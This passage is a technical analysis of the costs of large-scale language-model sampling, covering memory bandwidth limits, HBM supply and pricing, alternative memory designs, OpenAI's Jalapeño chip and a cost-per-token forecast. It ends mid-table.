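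The advantage of the recurrent state is its fixed size. If a model with Llama's 32 layers used only recurrent layers like Nano's, about 950 samples of any length would fit in an H100. With grouped-query attention and a shared prompt, 479 samples of 1,000 tokens would fit, or 47 of 10,000. The buffer method in *ReplaySSM* cuts state traffic by a factor of about 1.7, so the suffix length at which grouped-query attention breaks even with the recurrent state falls from about 990 to 570 tokens.

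Sparse attention moves the fewest bytes in every column of the table, but it gains little from sharing. The software can scan the indexer's keys for the prompt once for all samples, but each sample then chooses its own entries to read, and those reads make up most of the traffic in the table. vLLM (2026) likewise reports that in DeepSeek V4's sparse attention, scanning for and gathering the chosen entries takes longer than the arithmetic. Sharing starts to matter with very long prompts. At a million tokens, a single sample would read around 10 MB per layer, while each of 256 samples sharing the scan would read about 0.4 MB.

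Diffusion is poorly suited to drawing many samples from one prompt. With 13 passes per block, it does 13 times the arithmetic per token, and ordinary decoding of 256 samples already keeps a third of the H100's arithmetic units busy when each answer is 1,000 tokens long. At that length, a diffusion version of Llama 3 8B would produce about 3,600 tokens per second, compared with 16,900 for the ordinary version. It would catch up only when each answer reached about 6,000 tokens and fewer than 80 of them fit in memory.

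Speculative decoding fits better if only a few tokens are guessed at a time. If the main model accepts 80% of guesses and guessing takes no time, checking two guessed tokens per sample would make the 1,000-token step up to 2.3 times as productive. Checking four would make it only 1.9 times as productive, because the step would then be compute-bound.

When the prompt is long and answers are no more than about a thousand tokens, ordinary attention with a shared prompt is therefore at least as good as a recurrent model. Latent attention extends that range to several thousand tokens. For longer answers, recurrent and sparse designs move less data. Sparse attention with a packed cache looks best in theory at every length, but it depends on selection software that is still slow.

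### What extra samples are worth

How much this matters depends on whether many samples work better than one. The best-known measurements are in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper whose results Brown's thesis presents. Brown distinguishes coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, from precision, how often the software can pick out a correct sample.

If one sample solves a problem with probability p, then at least one of N samples solves it with probability

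1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, it has a 10% chance of solving it within 1,000 samples and a 63% chance within 10,000. Problems in a test set have widely varying success rates, and the model solves the easy ones first. Brown found that coverage often rose by about the same amount each time the number of samples grew tenfold, up to 10,000. On a set of competitive programming problems, a Google model with 2 billion weights solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000.

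Each further gain of the same size takes ten times the work, but sharing the prompt across samples reduces the total. In the Llama example, one H100 would take at least seven minutes per problem to generate 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens if it processed the prompt once, and about an hour if it reprocessed the prompt for every sample.

Higher coverage improves results only when something can check the answers, such as unit tests or a proof checker. Choosing the most common answer fails when the right one appears once in 10,000 samples. To choose among ten candidate repairs to real software without the hidden tests, Brown combined votes from model-written tests with the model's own choice. This closed about half of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection. The compute-heavy step of finding the relevant code was needed only once for all ten candidates.

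Spending the same effort on one longer answer may work better than drawing many samples. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compared the two on tasks about formal languages. Both helped, but prompting for a single, more careful line of reasoning used resources more efficiently. If that comparison counts tokens, it makes the long answer look more efficient than it is in chip time. In the Llama example, one 10,000-token answer takes about eight times as much chip time as ten 1,000-token answers, because the chip has much more suffix to reread for each token and can fit fewer samples. The long answer would have to be a good deal better than the ten short ones to be worth the time.

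Reinforcement learning allows less freedom in that choice, since methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization need several samples per prompt. The savings from sharing a prompt depend on the lengths of the prompt and the answers. Suppose training draws 16 answers of 8,000 tokens each to a 500-token maths problem. Reading the prompt's cache once for all 16 answers saves only about 10% of the cache traffic, and a design that reduced the traffic from reading the answers' own cache would help far more.

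Training on agent work could be quite different. In the recorded coding sessions that vLLM's tests use, the median turn has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. Sharing the input among sixteen samples of one such turn would cut cache reads to about a sixteenth. But in ordinary use, few sequences read the same history at the same time. Only 44% of the recorded sessions start subagents, typically four, and some of the subagents begin with a fresh context.

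## Why memory bandwidth grows slowly, and what could change it

Sharing a prompt, shrinking the cache and guessing tokens ahead all work around a shortage of memory bandwidth, so it matters why the shortage exists and whether it will last. An accelerator's bandwidth is the product of three numbers:

bandwidth = stacks per chip × pins per stack × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

The pins are the data connections between a stack of HBM and the processor. Rubin has eight stacks of 2,048 pins, and each pin carries 9.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s), for a total bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. The V100 had four stacks of 1,024 pins at about 1.8 Gb/s. Bandwidth grew 21-fold from the V100 to Rubin, with a factor of 2 from more stacks, another 2 from more pins per stack and 5.3 from faster pins.

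The next table follows a single stack through the generations that Ma and Patterson list, and adds HBM4E.

| Generation | Year | Pins | Top speed per pin | Bandwidth per stack | Largest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 Gb/s | 128 GB/s | 4 GB |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 GB |
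| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 64 GB |
| HBM4E | samples in 2026 | 2,048 | 16 | about 4,100 | 48 GB so far |

From the first HBM to HBM4, bandwidth per stack grew 16-fold in 13 years, or about 1.5-fold every two years. Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026) is the source for the HBM4E speed, which matches the 4 TB/s per stack reported two weeks earlier in Mujtaba's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026).

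Announced speeds tend to be higher than those of shipping products. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung has demonstrated an HBM4 stack at 3.3 TB/s, which works out to almost 13 Gb/s per pin. Rubin's pins run at 9.4 Gb/s. A future chip with eight HBM4E stacks at the full 16 Gb/s per pin would reach 33 TB/s, 1.7 times Rubin's bandwidth. Repeating Rubin's 2.4-fold gain would take about eleven such stacks. Micron expects volume production of HBM4E in 2027, according to Converge Digest. Samsung is promising twice HBM4E's performance for the generation after that, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* suggests that this could mean 4,096 pins per stack.

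### The edge of the chip

Adding pins and stacks is hard because there is little room for them. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that more than a thousand wires run between an HBM3E stack and its processor. That is too many for an ordinary circuit board, so the wires run through an interposer, a slab of silicon or similar material under both chips. The stack also has to sit right against the processor's edge to save energy and time. Only two of the four edges are available, because the links to other chips use the other two.

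A memory stack measures about 11 to 13 mm on a side, and the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is 33 mm long. Roughly three stacks therefore fit along each long side of the chip, or six in all.

Arithmetic units fill the chip's area, while memory traffic has to cross its edge. If engineers halve the size of every arithmetic unit, twice as many fit behind the same edge, and the compute-to-bandwidth ratio doubles unless the pins get faster. Joining several processor dies in a row adds edge as well as area. Blackwell joins two dies this way, which helps explain why its ratio barely differs from the H100's.

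Larger packages are also getting harder to build. According to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026), interposers cut from round wafers limit a package's size, and conventional cooling can't keep up with packages that draw several kilowatts.

### Taller stacks

More layers per stack give a chip more memory but little extra bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a 16-layer stack as four groups of four layers and lists 1,024 GB/s for an HBM3E stack. A single HBM3E layer can supply 256 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware, so four layers can supply as much data as the stack's pins can carry.

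Tall stacks are difficult to make. A stack has to be as tall as the processor next to it, which limits it to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard wafer. To fit 16 layers of HBM3E, SK hynix roughly halved the thickness of each layer and the gaps between them. Every layer also needs a bonding step that can fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, 89% of twelve-layer stacks and 85% of sixteen-layer ones. Patel and colleagues say real yields fall faster, because small misalignments in the lower layers build up.

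Beyond about 20 layers, heat becomes the main constraint. SK hynix's solution is hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder bumps between layers. Manufacturers first discussed using it for HBM4 and then for HBM4E, but it has been delayed repeatedly. The industry's standards body removed the most urgent reason to adopt it by relaxing the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres.

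Faster pins also produce more heat. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that pin speed should roughly double between HBM4E and HBM5, while the interface's power per square millimetre rises from 0.5 to more than 2 watts. Samsung proposes a block to carry the heat away, which it says lowers the peak temperature by over 35%.

### Three wafers for the price of one

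Memory cells are shrinking slowly, so making more HBM mostly requires more wafers. Ma and Patterson note that the industry used to quadruple the capacity of a memory die every three to six years, but quadrupling the 8-gigabit capacity of 2014 dies will take more than ten years.

HBM also takes up more wafer area than DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that it needs about three times as much silicon for the same capacity. Most of the extra area makes the memory faster. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, blocks of memory cells that can work at the same time, while a DDR5 die has 32. The extra banks need extra data paths and power lines, and vertical connections through the silicon take up more room. One HBM3E die supplies 256 GB/s, compared with about 8 GB/s for a DDR5 die. That is about 32 times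 the bandwidth for three times the area, or about 11 times as much per square millimetre.

Micron's engineer told the Hot Chips audience that HBM's penalty is "definitely not getting better" and that closing it would mean giving up performance. S&P Global (2026) also reports that Micron puts the figure above three and rising with each generation. Micron profits from scarce memory, so a second opinion is useful. Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix dies and find DDR4 85% denser than HBM3, which explains a penalty of less than two. Lower yields and the larger dies of newer generations could plausibly account for the rest, but the exact figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

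Futurum Group's *Samsung zHBM Stacks Memory on the GPU* estimates that HBM will take close to a quarter of the world's wafers for DRAM, the type of memory that includes both HBM and DDR5, in 2026. Because HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, that quarter yields only about a tenth of the bits. Doubling HBM output would require either new factories or another quarter of the wafers, which would otherwise go to phones, PCs and servers.

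### Where the arithmetic came from

Arithmetic grew faster because designers had more ways to increase it, but several of those are running out too.

Denser logic is the oldest source of growth in compute, but Samsung and Ahmad et al. both describe it as slowing. Specialised matrix units gave a large gain, but chip designers can make that switch only once. Number formats can be halved in length only twice more. Bigger packages still help, within the limits above, but they add edge, where memory connects, as well as area for compute.

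Designers still have other ways to add arithmetic speed. Rubin gained much more speed in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. OpenAI used an internal AI model to design circuits for its own chip and got matrix units 10% smaller than a human baseline, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). But a designer can make the changes that widened the gap most only once or twice, so I expect them to raise the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth more slowly in future. A chip maker that wanted a much higher ratio could still build a chip with one.

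### What other memories offer

Several proposals replace HBM or move it. The next table compares the candidates. The first row uses NVIDIA's published specifications for the Groq 3 LPU, described below, and the other rows use ballpark figures from Ma and Patterson. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Power | GB/s per watt | Time to read all of it |
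|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory of one Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | – | – | 3 microseconds |
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 40 W | 41 | 29 ms |
| One high-bandwidth flash stack | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | under 80 W | over 20 | 313 ms |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 0.05 TB/s | 12 W | 4 | 1.3 seconds |

Power also limits memory bandwidth. Patel and Singh put the energy of fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. The DDR5 row works out to about 1,900 picojoules, which is within that range. HBM4 needs only about 200 picojoules, but each additional TB/s still adds about 24 watts, so Rubin's 19.2 TB/s would take roughly 470 watts.

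### Chips built around on-chip memory

Groq, a chip start-up, kept the model in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor's own silicon, and used no HBM. Nvidia has since hired most of Groq's engineers and sells the Groq 3 LPU in racks of 256. Each LPU has almost eight times Rubin's bandwidth.

ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that a rack of Groq 3 LPUs has 128 GB of memory, 40 PB/s of memory bandwidth and 315 PFLOP/s of 8-bit compute. That is about 8 FLOPs per byte, compared with 911 for Rubin in the same format. Processing four vectors at a time is enough to keep the rack's arithmetic units busy, so it needs very little batching.

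SRAM's weakness is its limited capacity. The H100 in the earlier example holds about 80 GB of weights and cache when filled with Llama 3 8B and 59 sequences. Storing the same data would take 160 LPUs. Ma and Patterson point out that both Groq and Cerebras, which makes one chip from an entire silicon wafer, later had to add external memory because language models outgrew their SRAM.

Nvidia's solution is to split the work between GPUs and LPUs. The GPUs do the prefill and the attention part of decode, and the LPUs do most of the rest. This suits a chat service with small batches, where reading the weights takes most of the time. The LPUs help less with a bulk job, which has already spread the weight reads over a large batch. Its remaining bottleneck is attention, which batching can't help and which stays on the GPUs' HBM.

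According to Nvidia's own performance curves, adding LPUs raises the speed for each user up to fivefold at the fastest settings but lowers total throughput for the same power. ServeTheHome concludes that GPUs remain the most efficient choice when throughput is all that matters. One rack decodes 11,000 tokens per second with the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4. If that is its total output, the rack is using about 0.2% of its peak arithmetic rate, so something other than memory, probably the delay between chips, is limiting its speed. Nvidia says the racks went into full production in August 2026.

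### Moving arithmetic to the memory

A designer can put some processing in or near the memory instead of bringing more memory onto the processor. Ma and Patterson distinguish two versions that other papers often lump together. Processing-in-memory puts small processors on the memory die, next to the banks. Processing-near-memory puts them on a separate die close by.

Processing-in-memory gets 5 to 10 times the standard bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for processing-near-memory. But Ma and Patterson prefer processing-near-memory for data centres, mainly because of software. Each in-memory processor can reach only its own 32 to 64 MB, so the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3 8B would have to be split into about 250 to 500 pieces that rarely exchange data. Near-memory processors can work on pieces of 16 to 32 GB, large enough for the whole model. Processors on a memory die also take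 space away from storage, and they are slow and power-hungry because they are made in memory factories.

Patel and Singh are more hopeful. They call processing-in-memory the most promising near-term response to the memory wall and see it as a complement to GPUs. Samsung presented a working version in 2021, but five years later the major accelerators still don't use it. This lack of adoption fits Ma and Patterson's account better.

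The most natural place for near-memory processors is the base die, the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which connects the memory layers to the outside. Ma and Patterson estimate that arithmetic there would have the same bandwidth as ordinary HBM but use a half to a third of the power. Samsung, which already makes the base die for HBM4 in a 4-nanometre logic process, has a similar plan. Its main problems are limited space and heat.

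### Custom base dies

The more immediate use of that base die could reduce memory bandwidth relative to compute. The interface to the processor takes up much of the base die's area, and a matching interface and a memory controller take up space on the processor. Samsung's custom HBM uses a smaller interface and moves the controller into the stack, which frees space on the processor that could be used for more compute. ServeTheHome reports that chip designers are already moving their controllers into the stack.

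Custom HBM gives the buyer more control over the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, which can rise or fall depending on how designers use the space they save. Samsung presents that space as room for a larger processor. If designers fill it with arithmetic units and the pins stay the same, the ratio rises. If they use the shorter interface to fit more stacks along the edge, the ratio falls.

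### Stacking memory on the processor

The edge stops being a limit if the memory sits on top of the processor. The connections then run vertically across the whole area, so there can be many more of them and each can be very short. Samsung's version, zHBM, announced in August 2026, bonds the processor and memory layers directly to each other, without the interposer or the long-distance interface. Samsung estimates that four such stacks in a package with a 1,200-watt GPU would raise bandwidth significantly while saving about 100 watts.

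Of the designs in this section, stacking memory on top of the processor seems most likely to lower the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth by a lot, because bandwidth would grow with area just as arithmetic does. It would also encourage designers to use less arithmetic, because a processor under a stack of memory is difficult to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running its logic at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode would make little use of the lost FLOP/s. This would be a poor trade for prefill and training.

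No one sells a large accelerator like this yet. Stacking also ties the processor's design to the memory's, so a buyer could no longer easily switch suppliers. Ma and Patterson think the industry may need a common standard first.

### High-bandwidth flash

Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, stores far more data per die than DRAM. High-bandwidth flash stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *High Bandwidth Flash promises massive bandwidth and capacity* (2026) lists speed grades of 384 GB/s, 1.5 TB/s and 3.1 TB/s per stack, and gives a capacity 8 to 16 times that of HBM at about the same cost. SanDisk proposed the idea in 2025 and SK hynix joined later, but the specification is still being developed and the fastest grade has no date.

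Flash wears out with repeated writing, and each read takes microseconds. It can hold weights, which don't change during sampling, but not the part of a KV cache that grows with every token. Flash might also suit the cache for a long document that many users query for weeks. The cache for a training prompt, which the chip discards after a few minutes, is probably replaced too often.

OXMIQ Labs, a GPU design company, modelled a rack of 72 GPUs running Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, at 4 bits per weight. At equal cost and power, HBM gave the rack 20.7 TB of memory and 1,584 TB/s of bandwidth, while flash alone gave it 294.9 TB and 922 TB/s. Each GPU could hold the entire model with flash, whereas one copy took eight GPUs with HBM.

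So flash removes a capacity limit but raises the compute-to-bandwidth ratio, by a factor of 1.7 in this case. The added capacity helps a service that needs extra GPUs only for their memory. It does little for a sampling job that is short of bandwidth, because reading a full flash stack once takes about a third of a second, as the table above shows. Flash is most likely to be used for mixture-of-experts models with small batches, because they store many weights and read few of them at each step.

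### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, so each could run on its own kind of chip. A prefill chip could use cheap, slow memory, and a decode chip could have fewer arithmetic units. Nvidia planned a prefill chip called CPX for its Rubin racks, but by March 2026 the plan had changed. StorageReview writes that the CPX rack appears to have evolved into the Groq rack, in which the specialized chip now does decode and the general one does prefill.

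OpenAI argues against splitting work between specialised chips for two reasons. Moving work from one chip to another requires sending the KV cache across a network. The mix of work also changes through the day, so some of the chips would always be idle while their memory and network links kept drawing power.

The network argument looks weak for bulk sampling. Over a 600 GB/s link, the speed OpenAI gives for chips in one group, the cache for 8,192 tokens of Llama 3 8B would take 2 milliseconds to move, and the cache for the 142,000-token history of a typical coding session would take 31 milliseconds. Generating the answer takes much longer than either transfer, and samples that share a prompt need only one transfer. The point about idle chips is stronger, but it too applies more to a chat service than to reinforcement learning, where the operator chooses the lengths of the prompts and answers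 and can buy chips to match.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is the best evidence so far of how a large buyer sets the ratio of compute to memory bandwidth when it can choose. OpenAI designed the chip with Broadcom for inference only. It does 13.4 PFLOP/s in 4 bits and has 15.4 TB/s of bandwidth, 216 GiB (232 GB) of HBM4 and a package power rating of 700 watts. Tom's Hardware counted what appear to be six memory stacks in published photographs. With 2,048 pins per stack, each pin would run at 10 Gb/s, slightly faster than Rubin's.

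OpenAI's Jalapeño has 80% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin but only 38% of its 4-bit arithmetic. That gives it 870 FLOPs per byte, less than half of Rubin's ratio and slightly more than the first A100's. It needs a batch of 218 vectors to keep its arithmetic units busy.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak throughput per watt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on three open models and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times sooner. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, against chips that use the previous generation of memory. Blackwell produced one token per pass in these tests. When Blackwell Ultra used multi-token prediction instead, Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput on DeepSeek R1 shrank from 1.7 to 1.5 times.

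The headline gains of 50 to 100 times in throughput are a poor guide to bulk work. They are measured at the highest speed per user that Blackwell can reach, where its total throughput is very low. On DeepSeek R1, for instance, Blackwell produced 118 tokens per second per kilowatt at that speed, compared with 11,781 at its peak throughput.

The small gain at peak throughput is more surprising. Per watt of rated power, Jalapeño has 3.9 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra but only 1.8 times the arithmetic. On the two models OpenAI used to compare the chips, the measured gains were 1.5 and 1.7 times, much closer to the difference in arithmetic. This is probably because the test uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and seems to count both in the throughput. Most of the tokens therefore come from prefill, which is compute-bound. A test of decode alone, with many samples per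 prompt, would probably favour Jalapeño more.

Sampling speed is also limited by the time data spends crossing the chip and the network while arithmetic units wait. OpenAI calculated that the combined HBM bandwidth of 128 chips could support 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding, but acknowledged that the real system falls well below that. To reduce the delay, OpenAI paired each slice of the processor with its own slice of HBM. It says the third generation of the chip will aim to use more of the available bandwidth instead of simply adding more.

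OpenAI plans to start deploying its Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that there will be few systems in 2026 and more in 2027, and that OpenAI still depends on Nvidia for training. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have their own chips, and Google has chips for both training and inference.

### Is the surplus arithmetic a mistake?

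Ma and Patterson argue that the usual chip design, a processor of the largest printable size with as many FLOP/s as possible and several stacks of HBM, is poorly suited to decode. They note that until recently, GPUs and Google's TPUs for inference were just scaled-down training chips. They would judge a design by its performance relative to its total cost, power and carbon emissions, and by that standard idle arithmetic units are a waste.

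Idle arithmetic units may waste less than it seems. Memory makes up about 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPU dies and eight HBM4 stacks, so halving the processor would save only about 5% of the silicon area. It would save more than 5% of the cost, because advanced logic costs more per square millimetre than memory, but the chip would lose half its speed in prefill and training. Idle units can also be switched off, as Jalapeño does with parts a phase doesn't need. Designers therefore have little reason to leave out arithmetic units, even if decode seldom uses them.

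Models also change faster than chips. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores less than a hundredth as much cache per token as Llama 3 8B, so a buyer who had ordered an extreme decode chip for the older design would now own bandwidth that the newer one needs much less. GPUs still bring in around 80% of AI accelerator revenue, according to Patel and Singh, and a large part of the reason is their flexibility to handle different model designs.

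### What a buyer can change

Chips on sale or close to release already cover a very wide range of ratios. The table uses one number format per chip, and the last column adjusts for the format as before.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic | Bandwidth | FLOPs per byte | Vectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 15 PFLOP/s, 4-bit | 8 TB/s | 1,875 | 469 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 PFLOP/s, 4-bit | 19.2 TB/s | 1,823 | 456 |
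| OpenAI Jalapeño | 13.4 PFLOP/s, 4-bit | 15.4 TB/s | 870 | 218 |
| Nvidia H20-3e | 0.148 PFLOP/s, 16-bit | 4.8 TB/s | 31 | 31 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1.2 PFLOP/s, 8-bit | 150 TB/s | 8 | 4 |

The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth varies a hundredfold between chips from the same few years, so no law of physics fixes it. US export rules limited how much arithmetic Nvidia could sell in China, so it made the H20 line for that market with most of the arithmetic left out. OpenAI took nine months to get from an initial chip design to a finished one with half the ratio of Nvidia's Rubin.

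But a lower ratio doesn't by itself make sampling faster. Removing arithmetic units lowers the ratio but leaves a memory-bound job running at the same speed, though the chip may use less power and cost less. Only more bandwidth would speed the job up, and bandwidth depends on chip edges, cooling and DRAM wafers, which a buyer can't change by ordering a different design. By Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM bandwidth also became about 35% more expensive per GB/s between 2023 and 2025, while bandwidth from ordinary memory got cheaper.

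Physics and manufacturing determine the price of memory bandwidth, while buyers choose how much computing power to pair with it. Stacking memory on the processor could change that price, but not soon. Until then, buyers also compete for the same supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Micron had allocated its entire 2026 supply before the year began.

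## Forecasting the cost of large-scale sampling

What buyers pay for a chip and its bandwidth ends up in the cost of every token they sample:

cost per token = hourly cost of the chip ÷ tokens per hour

The byte and FLOP counts from the earlier sections give the tokens per hour. Each sequence in the batch gains one token per step, so

tokens per hour = 3,600 × sequences ÷ step time in seconds

step time = the longer of (FLOPs per step ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes per step ÷ bandwidth)

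sequences that fit = (memory capacity − weights − shared cache) ÷ cache per sequence

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), estimates that owning and running one GPU costs an operator $1.84 an hour for Blackwell, $2.36 for Blackwell Ultra and $3.57 for Rubin. These figures cover the hardware, the data centre and the electricity. Renting costs more, because the owner adds a profit.

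The next table applies the model to Llama 3 8B at 16 bits on a Blackwell Ultra chip whose 288 GB of memory is full.

| Job | Sequences | Reading per step | Arithmetic per step | Tokens/s | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts of 8,192 tokens | 253 | 36 ms | 2 ms | 7,000 | $0.093 |
| 1,000-token answers to one 8,192-token prompt, read once | 2,066 | 36 ms | 17 ms | 57,400 | $0.011 |
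| Separate texts of 100 tokens | 20,700 | 36 ms | 134 ms | 155,000 | $0.004 |

Running the same model on the same chip costs 22 times as much per token in the first job as in the last. All three costs are lower limits. Ordinary decode software may reach only a third or a quarter of the speed that memory allows, which would multiply the first job's cost by three or four.

Doubling the chip's memory capacity would make the first job about 3% cheaper per token, because the weights take only 16 GB. Llama 3 70B's weights take 140 GB, which leaves room on the same chip for 55 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Doubling the capacity would make room for 162 and produce 47% more tokens per second of reading memory.

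### Four years of growth

Suppose FLOP/s grows 3× every two years and bandwidth 1.6×, the rates fitted to Gholami and colleagues' data, while hourly cost and capacity stay the same. After four years, arithmetic is 9 times as fast and memory reads are 2.56 times as fast. The two memory-bound jobs in the table then cost about 39% as much per token as today, and the compute-bound job costs 11% as much. The most expensive job goes from costing 22 times as much per token as the cheapest to costing 78 times as much.

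A job gets the full ninefold gain in FLOP/s only if its arithmetic takes at least 3.5 times as long as its reading today. The 100-token job is just above that threshold, at 3.7 times. A job whose arithmetic takes only twice as long as its reading becomes memory-bound and speeds up 5.1 times.

These growth rates would have given a poor forecast of bandwidth in the recent past, as the chips in the earlier table show.

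| Four-year period | Growth in 8-bit arithmetic | Growth in bandwidth | Growth in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at 3× and 1.6× every two years | 9× | 2.6× | 3.5× |
| First A100 (2020) to Blackwell (2024) | 8.0× | 5.1× | 1.6× |
| H100 (2022) to Rubin (2026) | 8.8× | 5.7× | 1.5× |

The arithmetic forecast was close both times, but bandwidth grew about twice as fast as predicted. Some of that growth came from larger packages, which hold eight memory stacks instead of five. Larger packages also cost more, so the growth in bandwidth per chip overstates the growth in bandwidth per dollar.

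### What a dollar buys

Dividing each chip's specifications by its hourly cost corrects for this.

| For one dollar | Blackwell (2024) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read from HBM, in petabytes | 15.7 | 12.2 | 19.4 |
| 4-bit arithmetic, in billion billion FLOPs | 19.6 | 22.9 | 35.3 |
| Memory held for one hour, in GB | 104 | 122 | 81 |

From Blackwell to Rubin, bandwidth per chip rose 2.4-fold, but bandwidth per dollar rose only 24%. Arithmetic per dollar rose 80% at 4 and 8 bits but fell at 16 bits, where Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell at 1.9 times the hourly cost. A compute-bound 16-bit job therefore costs about 20% more on Rubin. Blackwell Ultra is worse value than plain Blackwell for a job that needs only bandwidth, because its extra cost pays for capacity and 4-bit arithmetic.

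The table relies on one firm's cost estimates from July 2026, made before Nvidia lowered Rubin's listed bandwidth. At the earlier figure of 22 TB/s, bandwidth per dollar would have risen by 42%.

### Memory's share of the cost

HBM is the largest part of the cost of making an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that, across chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, HBM rose from 52% of component spending at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while processor dies stayed near 13–14%. The 63% could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if all the cost estimates are off at once. Component spending excludes racks, networking and buildings.

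According to Ma and Patterson, HBM's price per gigabyte and price per GB/s both rose by a factor of about 1.35 between 2023 and 2025. By 2025, the cost of DDR4 had fallen to 0.54 times its 2022 level per gigabyte and 0.45 times per GB/s.

Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58–63% in the second and 13–18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast of another 10–15% for the fourth, which would bring the year's increase to about fourfold. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites a different research firm, Counterpoint, which found that third-quarter DRAM revenue was up 369% on the year with shipments up only about 4%. This implies a similar increase, with the average price per bit rising about 4.5-fold.

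The outlook for 2027 is less clear. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects prices to rise by 8–31% over the year, with smaller increases each half-year. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to fall by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects the number of bits shipped to keep growing, and that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. Both supply forecasts could be true if the cuts fall on buyers without such agreements.

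Ma and Patterson consider the 2026 surge temporary and expect HBM to keep getting more expensive relative to ordinary DRAM. But the two prices are linked. HBM sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5 and needs about three times the wafer area, so a wafer of HBM brings in roughly 1.7 times as much revenue. If DDR5 prices doubled and HBM prices stayed the same, a wafer of DDR5 would bring in more, giving memory makers a reason to switch back to it.

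HBM would account for about 6–10% of the estimated $3.57 hourly cost of sampling. TrendForce gives a 2027 price range for HBM4 of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, so Rubin's 288 GB would cost about $6,900 to $12,700. Spread over four years of constant use, that is 20 to 36 cents an hour.

The share is much larger if chip makers add a fixed percentage markup to their costs. HBM would then account for about 63% of the chip's price. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, so HBM could make up at most about 38% of the hourly cost. The true effect of a price rise probably lies between these two cases, depending on how much of the rise the chip makers absorb.

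TrendForce's own estimate for the whole market is far higher. Its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total spending grows by another 50%. Those figures imply that memory spending more than doubles in 2027 and spending on everything else falls by about 9%. Such a fall seems hard to believe during a building boom, but even half the predicted shift toward memory would make memory prices a major part of any forecast.

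### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows what tokens that cost $100 today would cost in four years. Where it gives a range, the two ends assume that HBM makes up 10% and 38% of the hourly cost. In the rows where HBM prices matter, the model multiplies hourly cost by 1 + share × (growth factor of HBM spending per chip − 1) and holds every other cost constant.

| Assumption | Memory-bound job | Compute-bound job |
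|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s 3×, bandwidth 1.6×, constant hourly cost | $39 | $11 |
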